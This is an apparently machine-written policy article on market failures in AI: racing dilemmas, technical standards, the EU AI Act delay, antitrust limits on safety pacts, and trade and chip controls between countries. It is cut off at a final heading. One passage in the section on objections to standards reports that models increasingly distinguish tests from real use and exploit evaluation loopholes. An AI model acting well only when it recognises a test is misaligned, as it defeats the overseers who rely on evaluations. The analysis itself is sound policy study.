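# Global standards, public-interest regulation and windfall clauses as responses to market failures in AI

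## The market failures at issue and the instruments proposed

A market failure occurs when private buying and selling leaves people worse off than an available alternative would. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers several complaints: that companies impose costs on people who are not their customers, that they spend too little on safety, that a few suppliers dominate chips and cloud computing, and that outsiders cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one. One proposed remedy is international technical standards, which are published specifications for building, testing or managing a product. Another is public-interest regulation, binding rules that make companies serve aims beyond profit, such as safety, fair access or fair prices. A third is the windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of any extremely large future profits from AI. Other common proposals are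 subsidies, taxes and public ownership of shares.

### Kinds of failure

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not in its price. For example, a utility has to forecast how much power data centres will need and build for it. If they then use less, the regulator may let the utility recover the cost of the unused capacity from all its customers, including households that don't use AI. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe Ohio's response, a tariff that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Faivre and Cen also count the general rise in local electricity prices as an externality. This is more contestable, because many economists would say that a price rise caused by new demand transfers money from buyers to sellers.

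The classic remedy is a Pigouvian tax, an idea that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou's work in 1920. The tax equals the harm an activity does to others, so that the activity's price reflects its full cost. Setting it requires an estimate of that harm, which is feasible for idle power lines but close to guesswork for a small chance of catastrophe.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that the supplier cannot withhold from people who do not pay. A published method for detecting deception in AI models is close to a public good. Any rival can adopt it for free, so the company that paid for the research keeps only part of the benefit, and each company has reason to wait for another to do the work. AI models meet only the first condition, since millions of people can use one at once but its owner can charge for access. *Beyond Private or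 Public* (2025) gives a formal argument that owners restrict access more than is best for society. That conclusion depends on restrictions preventing more benefit than harm, which may not be the case for a model that is good at breaking into computers.

Information asymmetry arises when one side of a deal knows something important that the other side cannot check. George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars explains how this harms a market. Buyers who cannot tell a sound car from a bad one offer the price of an average car, so owners of sound cars withdraw. The average quality then drops, and the price falls again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the point to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. A business dealing with an agent cannot observe whether the agent's owner controls it well, so an owner who spends money on control earns little extra for it.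 An audit or certificate helps because a careless company would find it expensive to fake. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) makes a similar case for standardised disclosure to investors, insurers and corporate buyers. Disclosure may not be enough when a product harms strangers, because customers who know about the harm may buy it anyway.

The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles argue that regulators, too, often do not know what developers really believe about the risks, which makes both taxes and liability rules hard to set. Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026) report this argument in *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation.

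Market power is a seller's ability to hold its price above cost, or to keep rivals out, without losing its customers. The evidence for it is stronger in AI chips and cloud computing than in language models. According to the OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the main AI chips, in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Between January 2024 and April 2026, however, the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80%, and the number of developers rose from 9 to 47. Leading firms typically stayed at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months. The OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow, because chips, data and skilled people remain scarce and the largest firms operate at several levels of the supply chain.

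Market power produces economic rent, which is profit above what is needed to keep a firm's capital and labour in their present use. Suppose a chip maker would make the same chips for a yearly profit of $10 billion, but earns $60 billion because customers have no alternative supplier. The other $50 billion is rent. In principle, a government could tax it away without reducing chip production, which is why tax designers and supporters of windfall clauses are interested in rents. But some of what looks like rent after a firm succeeds is the prospective return that persuaded investors to fund a risky venture.

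### Coordination games and prisoner's dilemmas

A coordination failure is an outcome that every party would trade for another but none can leave by acting alone. Two different situations fit that description. Suppose two frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are choosing a format for reporting safety tests. Format A is somewhat better than format B, but it matters more that both firms use the same one. In each cell, Firm 1's payoff comes first.

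| | Firm 2 uses A | Firm 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses A** | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **Firm 1 uses B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both firms use B, a firm that switches alone sees its payoff drop from 3 to 1, so the worse format can survive for years. Once both agree on A, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so a standards body needs to do little more than announce it. Real firms often favour the format they already use and disagree over which to adopt, but once they settle on one, the firm that preferred the other still has no reason to defect.

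Now suppose the same firms are deciding whether to delay a release for testing.

| | Firm 2 delays | Firm 2 releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm 1 releases now** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If Firm 2 delays, Firm 1 earns 5 by releasing and 3 by delaying. If Firm 2 releases, Firm 1 earns 1 by releasing and 0 by delaying. Releasing gives Firm 1 the higher payoff either way, and the same is true for Firm 2, so both release and earn 1 instead of the 3 they would earn if both delayed. A promise to delay doesn't change these payoffs, and each firm gains 2 by breaking it if the other keeps it. With a fine of 3 on untested releases, releasing yields 2 if the other firm delays and −2 if it releases, so delaying is better in both cases. But somebody has to detect the breach and collect the fine. The table also leaves out everyone except the two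 firms. If an untested release endangers the public as well, even the testing that the firms would jointly choose may be too little.

Real companies may not face these payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the objection that racing to build artificial general intelligence is not in a company's own interest, because it increases risks that the company shares. If each 5 in the table is changed to a 2, to allow for the firm's own losses in an accident, a firm does best to delay when its rival delays, but still does best to release when its rival releases. This is a stag hunt, in which an agreement can hold as long as each side trusts the other to keep it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and the race for capability as a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating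 against Catastrophe*, derive both patterns from one model, in which only racing is stable when the risk of disaster is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between.

Trust in the rival seems to matter to people too, though the evidence is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Behaviour did not differ significantly between the 60% and 90% ceilings, and attitudes to risk did not predict it. In unplanned analyses, participants chose the unsafe option more often after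 their opponent had done so. They also chose it more often when trailing in the race, but this effect was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. Setbacks affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment does not model harm to the public.

Events of September 2026 show the limits of what one company can do alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But Amodei argued that limiting the rate of progress would require the whole industry and help from governments. Even talk of a pact carried a legal risk. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI,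 SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom but questioned whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

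### Evidence that competition erodes safety

The broadest official assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It lists market failures as one of four obstacles to managing AI risk, and treats information asymmetries separately, though economists usually count them as a market failure. The report argues that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In its example, someone uses a system to make sexual images of a person without consent, and the harm to the victim is not reflected in what the product cost to develop. The report also argues that a firm that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals, and that countries may face a similar choice.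 The law may not correct these incentives, because responsibility for a harm is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and courts may struggle to trace it to any one design decision.

Bengio and colleagues qualify nearly all of these claims with "may", and their sources justify the caution. They base the general claim about incentives largely on a textbook of environmental economics, a review of tobacco regulation and a paper on short-termism in the financial crisis. They support the trade-off between speed and safety mainly with formal models of AI races and essays on cooperation. None of these sources measures how much testing a company gives up when a rival speeds up. Bengio and colleagues also find little evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

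The direct evidence from companies is anecdotal. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats OpenAI's closure of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems, as one sign of a race to the bottom, but a company can close a team for many reasons. Such a race is plausible, and industry leaders attest to it, but it is unknown how strong the effect is or how much regulation it would justify. The paper proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance so that insurers would enforce a minimum level of safety.

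### Unequal gains

A market with none of these failures could still leave almost everything to a few people. Economists do not count inequality by itself as a market failure, because moving a dollar from a shareholder to a displaced worker makes the worker richer and the shareholder poorer. Whether to move it is a question of justice. Likewise, Faivre and Cen accept that replacing workers is not itself an externality, but they argue that it can cause externalities, as when governments lose payroll taxes just as they have to pay for more benefits and retraining.

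Many authors treat market failure and inequality together, partly because rents connect them. Le Quesne and colleagues summarise the work of Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who trace inequality from AI both to the surplus that innovators capture and to wages that fall relative to the returns on capital. Market power can explain the captured surplus, but the relative fall in wages could occur without any market failure, in a perfectly competitive economy.

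Writers and artists supply much of the material on which developers train models, often without payment, and the models then compete with them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* a US court held that training on books was fair use, so the lack of payment may be lawful. It is still a market failure if creators respond by producing less, since readers and AI developers then lose too. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues more broadly that information producers without market power struggle to get paid because their work is so easy to copy.

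Another market failure is that the owners of frontier developers collect the gains while everyone bears the risk of a catastrophe, including future generations and people who own no shares. A tax equal to the expected harm would correct the companies' incentives however the government used the revenue. Paying the revenue to those who bear the risk would also address the objection that this is unfair. Other proposals start from concerns about distribution. The Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, which presents a catalogue of policy ideas, opens by claiming that governments have no plan for large-scale job losses.

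### Matching instruments to failures

Market failures interact, so matching one instrument to each is useful only as a start. *Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models how AI output enters the training data of later AI systems and lowers its quality for everyone. In the model, the best policy is a tax on AI if the industry is competitive, because no firm accounts for this harm, but a subsidy if the industry is concentrated, because firms produce too little. A government that considered only the externality would therefore tax a concentrated industry when it should subsidize it. Most instruments also suffer from leakage, in which activity moves to places or firms that a rule or tax does not reach. Leakage is the main reason for seeking international versions of these instruments.

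| Instrument | How it works | What it is meant to correct |
|---|---|---|
| International technical standards | Companies adopt a common specification; an outside body may check that they meet it | Coordination failure over formats and methods; information asymmetry |
| Common rules between countries | States accept shared limits and ways of verifying them | Prisoner's dilemmas between states; cross-border externalities; leakage |
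| Mandatory testing and licensing | The law bars a release until the developer has passed certain checks | Externalities; prisoner's dilemma over speed; information asymmetry |
| Liability and compulsory insurance | Companies pay for the harm they cause, or buy cover against it | Externalities |
| Utility-style regulation | A regulator sets prices or terms of access | Market power |
| Public provision | A public body runs data centres or models itself | Market power; shortage of public goods |
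| Subsidies for safety research and compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) | Public money pays for work whose benefits no single company can keep, or gives outsiders access to scarce machines | Shortage of public goods; market power |
| Pigouvian tax | A company pays a charge equal to the harm it does to others | Externalities |
| Tax on rents | The state takes a share of profit above a normal return | Rents from market power; unequal gains |
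| Windfall clause | A company binds itself in advance to give away part of extreme profits | Unequal gains; possibly the incentive to race |
| Equity tax and sovereign wealth fund | A company pays tax in its own shares, and an investment fund owned by a state or its citizens holds them | Unequal gains |
| Transfers between countries | Countries where AI profits arise share revenue with others | Unequal gains between countries |

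## How technical standards for AI are written and gain force

The argument for governing AI through international standards goes back to Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance*, a 2019 report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cihon observed that existing standards bodies had spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries and led companies to spend heavily on environmental performance. These bodies knew how to bring experts to agreement, and markets, regulators and trade law could then enforce the standards, even though they were formally voluntary. Cihon also warned that the committees working on AI were mostly trying to make markets more efficient or address ethical concerns, which might do little for safety in basic research, and that the leading AI laboratories were largely absent from them.

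### ISO/IEC 42001

In December 2023 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to manage its work with AI. To meet the standard, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It must also justify leaving out any of the controls the standard suggests. The standard does not set a maximum error rate or prohibit any capability.

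The members of ISO and IEC are national bodies, which send experts to a joint committee on AI called SC 42. If enough members support a proposal and offer experts, a working group writes a draft, and the members comment and vote on successive versions. At the main vote, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Most of the experts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time and travel. The standards bodies earn money by selling the finished text.

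A conformity assessment checks whether a product or process meets a standard. A company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside certifier, but ISO does not certify anyone. For ISO/IEC 42001, the certifier first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The company pays the certifier and chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate covering four of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. These announcements show that leading firms want certificates, but not how many firms hold them or whether certification changes what they do.

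Nobody appears to have compared certified AI companies with similar uncertified ones. The nearest evidence comes from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that also sets requirements for procedures, not results. In a 2005 study of more than 3,000 US facilities, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones, after allowing for differences in past emissions and compliance. This is encouraging, but US factories already had to measure and report their emissions, so managers could see whether the standard was working. AI companies have no comparable measure of how dangerous their models are.

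### EN 18286 and the delay to the EU's AI Act

Standards have more legal force in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The details come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat them as complying with the parts of the law the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. The EU has used this approach since 1985, according to the Commission's reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry into how the AI standards came about.

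Following a standard can also spare a company an outside audit. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers assess their own conformity. Providers of certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may do so only if they apply harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, an independent body must do the assessment.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 came out in the meantime, but the Commission concluded that it would not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The standard and the Act define risk differently and give the management system different purposes. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty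 on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. This difference matters for externalities, because a company can manage every risk to its own objectives and still neglect harm to strangers that costs it nothing. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to consider effects on individuals and society, but largely lets them decide how much weight to give those effects.

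JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts, and an association of small businesses led the working group for this standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer association ANEC contributed from the beginning. CEN sent a draft to its national members for comment in October 2025. DIN, Germany's standards body, took public comments until 20 April 2026 and sold copies of the draft from €149.80. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June 2026 and had published it by the end of July. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. That was nearly three and a half years after the first request and more than 17 months after the deadline.

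Adam Leon Smith, in a newsletter on AI standards, attributes the delay to the task's complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. Parts of the Act also had no counterpart in existing international work. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

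In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and allowed standards to skip the final vote if the earlier round of comments went well. If a standard skips the vote, the committee will deal with the comments only in the next version. The Commission could have written its own "common specifications" instead, but told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so.

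The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI before most of the standards were ready. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those rules would have applied.

| High-risk systems | Original start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
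| AI in products that EU safety laws already cover (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Parliament and Council attributed the postponement partly to the late standards and partly to delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies, so faster work by JTC 21 might not have kept the original dates. The postponement also has a lasting effect, because the rules will not cover a system already on the market when they start to apply unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

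EN 18286 covers providers of high-risk systems and is not aimed at the development of frontier models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the Commission has endorsed a code of practice for general-purpose models. Neither EN 18286 nor ISO/IEC 42001 would stop a developer from training a model that it could not control.

### Other routes from voluntary to binding

A standard can become binding without a law like the AI Act. A health service might accept bids for diagnostic software only from certified suppliers, so any supplier that wants the contract must get certified. Private buyers can also set such terms. If a bank's contract requires a supplier to follow ISO/IEC 42001 and the supplier stops doing so, the bank can sue for breach. However, buyers enforce a standard only as far as they care about it, and they may not care about harm to people outside the contract.

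Insurers can make certification a condition of cover or charge certified firms less. Either would make sense if certified firms had fewer accidents, but insurers need claims data to find out, and there is very little for rare, severe accidents. BSI, the British standards body, sells EN 18286, and its *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists lower exposure to liability among the standard's benefits. The standard is only months old, and no published court ruling has yet tested that claim.

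Courts may consider standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A developer that ignored a well-known standard would find it harder to defend itself. Following the standard would count in its favour but wouldn't guarantee that it avoided liability. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, even though most of the industry did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could similarly find a developer liable despite its compliance with an AI standard if the standard had fallen behind the technology.

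Trade law gives international standards a further advantage over national ones. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments that regulate products must base their rules on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A rule based on such a standard is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. These provisions were an important part of Cihon's case, but the exception is broad. A government could invoke it with reasons like those the Commission gave for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001. It is also unclear how far an agreement about products applies to AI that companies supply as an online service.

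ISO standards were meant to let one text serve everywhere, but ISO/IEC 42001 has not achieved that in Europe. The duplication is only partial, because according to BSI, companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 system can map it to the EU AI Act's obligations and extend it. But if other large markets also write their own versions, compliance will cost more, and small firms will find it hardest to pay.

### Objections to relying on standards

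One objection to management standards is that a company can be certified and still make dangerous products. An auditor checks that the company has a procedure for assessing risk and follows it, but the procedure may miss the risk. Defenders reply that an unsafe company is more likely to have no procedure, and that records help investigators after an accident. The Commission wants more than procedures from the standards it cites. Its checklist for reviewing them calls for reproducible tests and for requirements on the design and properties of products, rather than on the competence or resources of the company. EN 18286 deliberately covers a company's management, so other standards from JTC 21 will have to supply the tests.

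It is doubtful whether adequate tests exist, at least for the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a standard prescribed a particular test, a model that behaves well only when it recognises the test could therefore pass. Standards also take years to write, whereas leading models are typically overtaken within a few months.

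A standard could specify who has to test a model, what access they need and what they must publish, and leave the choice of tests to a separate document that experts revise every few months. It would stay useful for longer than a standard that prescribes particular tests, but a company could follow every step and still use a weak test. As long as the science of testing is immature, any standard will have to trade off the information that detailed tests give buyers against the longer life of general procedures.

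Another complaint, made to the Ombudsman by the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory, is that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The group asked for the experts' affiliations and the consultants' clients to be published. The Commission replied that writing standards requires industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of standards. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

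That figure is hard to check. The Commission holds no official statistics on the subject, the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliation without consent. The total also includes independents, some of whom may be the kind of consultants the complaint was about. A head count also doesn't measure influence, which depends on who has time to attend meetings and write text. According to AI Standards Hub, before the first drafts went out for comment, outsiders could follow the work only by getting access to committee meetings or piecing it together from minutes.

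The EU funds four organisations to provide some counterweight in standard-setting. Its grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC, €833,000 for an environmental coalition, €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation and €1.65 million for Small Business Standards, which leads the working group behind EN 18286. These grants cover all their work on European standards, not only AI. The environmental coalition mostly observes the AI committee without joining its technical discussions, and the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process still hinder such groups.

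In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission interprets the ruling as applying to a standard only once it has cited that standard in the Official Journal, and says it must withhold the preparatory documents because disclosure would hurt CEN and CENELEC commercially. On that view, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October 2026, but the public has no right to see the minutes that would show who argued for what.

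### Antitrust limits on agreements between companies

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to write a standard together. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Courts usually apply this rule to open standard-setting, and a 2004 law requires them to do so for standards organisations, but not for the companies that take part in them.

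A shared format for reporting safety tests therefore carries fairly little legal risk, as long as companies don't use it to shut out rivals. An agreement to delay new models carries much more, because it limits what customers can buy. This is a problem for safety policy because firms are also tempted to break agreements of this kind.

Restrictions on competition are hard to defend on safety grounds under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their society was right to ban competitive bidding because it would lead to cheap and dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because, under the rule of reason, courts assess effects on competition and do not accept the defence that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by arguing that an accident would destroy trust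 in the whole market, or that customers cannot judge safety for themselves, but these arguments are similar to the one the engineers made.

Subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow down together, arguing that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they want to represent a nationwide class of people who pay for the companies' chatbots. They allege that the companies reached much of the agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior staff of several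 laboratories acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs object to collective restraint, not to a company slowing down by its own decision or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. To win, they will have to prove there was an agreement. Public statements of support for an idea are weak proof, since US courts require more than evidence that rivals behaved alike. But a weak case can still deter others, because the mere possibility of enforcement can be enough to put off cautious companies, according to an article on safety collaboration in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) raised the same concern about joint testing and information sharing almost a year before the lawsuit.

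Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption. Three days after the essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three companies were already working together. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

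Officials were suspicious of the request. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the waiver in Amodei's essay. Outside the government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. An exemption could protect the leading developers. If the four largest all agreed to wait six months, they would save money and keep their customers, and they could press for the same delay to apply to smaller rivals.

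The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that represents many US companies, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another suggested that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. A third, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies weigh safety against competition at all, because other social aims could then justify other cartels. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers without names or numbers, so the article is more useful for its arguments than as a survey.

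Firms currently have little guidance on collaborating with competitors. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, recounts in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the Biden administration withdrew the agencies' 2000 guidelines on such collaboration at the end of its term. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidelines. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, asked them to treat standards and safety testing as often good for competition. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, asked them to treat safety standards favourably if they are open to all, and to restore a safe harbour for firms with a combined market share of up to 20%. The leading AI developers would probably exceed that limit if they acted together.

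The Chamber's experts mentioned two quicker options, a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan, and an advisory opinion from the FTC. Either would make it safer for companies to exchange test results or agree on a reporting format. But neither binds private plaintiffs, so a letter approving a slowdown would not have prevented the subscribers from suing. Only Congress could give that protection, and almost none of the experts wanted it to. One expert preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to keep AI safe. Companies that separately obey such a rule have made no agreement with one another, which avoids most of the antitrust problem.

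## How countries could hold one another to common rules

Leakage is one reason a government may set weaker AI rules than it would like. If a government requires months of testing before release, a developer may train its next model elsewhere, taking jobs and tax revenue with it. Nobody has measured how much AI investment moves in response to safety rules. Environmental rules have a longer record, and in a 2017 review Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found only small effects on trade and on where firms built plants. AI companies can serve customers from almost anywhere, which could make them more mobile than factories, but few places have enough power, chips and skilled staff for them.

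Governments also fear losing a strategic race. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe that lawmakers in both the United States and China appear to have retreated from ambitious proposals to avoid falling behind each other. Much of the benefit of caution also goes to people in other countries. A country that stops its developers from releasing a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen protects everyone, but bears the whole burden itself. If another country releases an equivalent model, even the cautious country's own citizens gain little.

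Suppose ten identical countries are each deciding whether to adopt strict rules. Adoption costs a country $6 billion a year in compliance and lost investment, and cuts expected losses from accidents by $1.5 billion in each of the ten countries, including its own. If all ten adopt, each gains $15 billion and pays $6 billion, so each is $9 billion better off. But whatever the others do, a country loses $4.5 billion by adopting, because it pays $6 billion and gets back only $1.5 billion.

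Now suppose countries with strict rules refuse to buy AI products from countries without them, and each refusal costs the seller's country $1 billion a year.

| Other countries with strict rules | Gain from adopting if trade is free | Gain from adopting if strict countries refuse lax countries' products |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$4.5 billion | −$4.5 billion |
| 4 | −$4.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 5 | −$4.5 billion | +$0.5 billion |
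| 9 | −$4.5 billion | +$4.5 billion |

Once five others have adopted the rules, a country that stays out loses $5 billion in sales, which is more than the $4.5 billion it saves. The trade restriction has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and six countries that adopt together can start the agreement. In practice, a few large markets would matter more than many small ones. The example also leaves out what buyers lose when they refuse foreign products. That loss would raise the number of countries needed and tempt members to make exceptions.

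### Certifying countries and restricting trade

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose using trade to hold countries to common rules. Governments would set up an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards, which each country would write into its own law. In one version, developers would need a licence to train any model using more than a certain amount of computation, and operators would need one to run any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, after checking that they had passed such laws and could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

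National regulators would inspect the companies, because a government with a leading AI industry is unlikely to let foreign officials study its firms' methods. A small country without a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf.

Punishing a country that breaks an agreement is costly, so each government would rather leave it to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. A country that kept trading with an uncertified neighbour would risk its own certificate, so enforcement would happen by default. But such an agreement would take more political will to launch, and the departure of one major market could set off a chain of exits.

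The organisation would have to check that regulators enforce the law as well as that parliaments have passed it, because a government could cheat by enforcing it leniently against its favourite developer. Customs officers would have to know which AI was used to make a product, but a car part designed with an uncertified model looks like any other. The proposal also excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so a government could escape the rules by moving a dangerous project into its defence ministry.

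A smaller club of friendly countries could start sooner and offer access to members' markets, models or chips as the reward for joining. Trager and colleagues expect that club members would share sensitive information more readily, but that outsiders would respect the club's standards less. The club would also have to watch for members reselling chips to outside countries for profit. If the United States and China each led a club, each could do without the other's market, and the race between them would continue.

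### Controlling the supply of chips

Chips are easier to track than software. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain with very few companies at key stages. ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Inspectors at these plants could record every new chip and track it to a registered data centre. Smugglers might divert some chips in transit, but nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

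Chips already in use are harder to control. The research organisation Epoch AI identified facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to their owners. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As developers learn to do more with less compute, a forbidden project will fit into a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searches for hidden sites will fail before monitoring of known sites does.

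Control of chips is also uneven, because the few countries that host the key suppliers can deny chips to others, while most countries have no similar leverage over those few. Chip controls are therefore better suited to imposing rules on outsiders than to making the strongest countries keep their own promises.

### Inspection and technical verification

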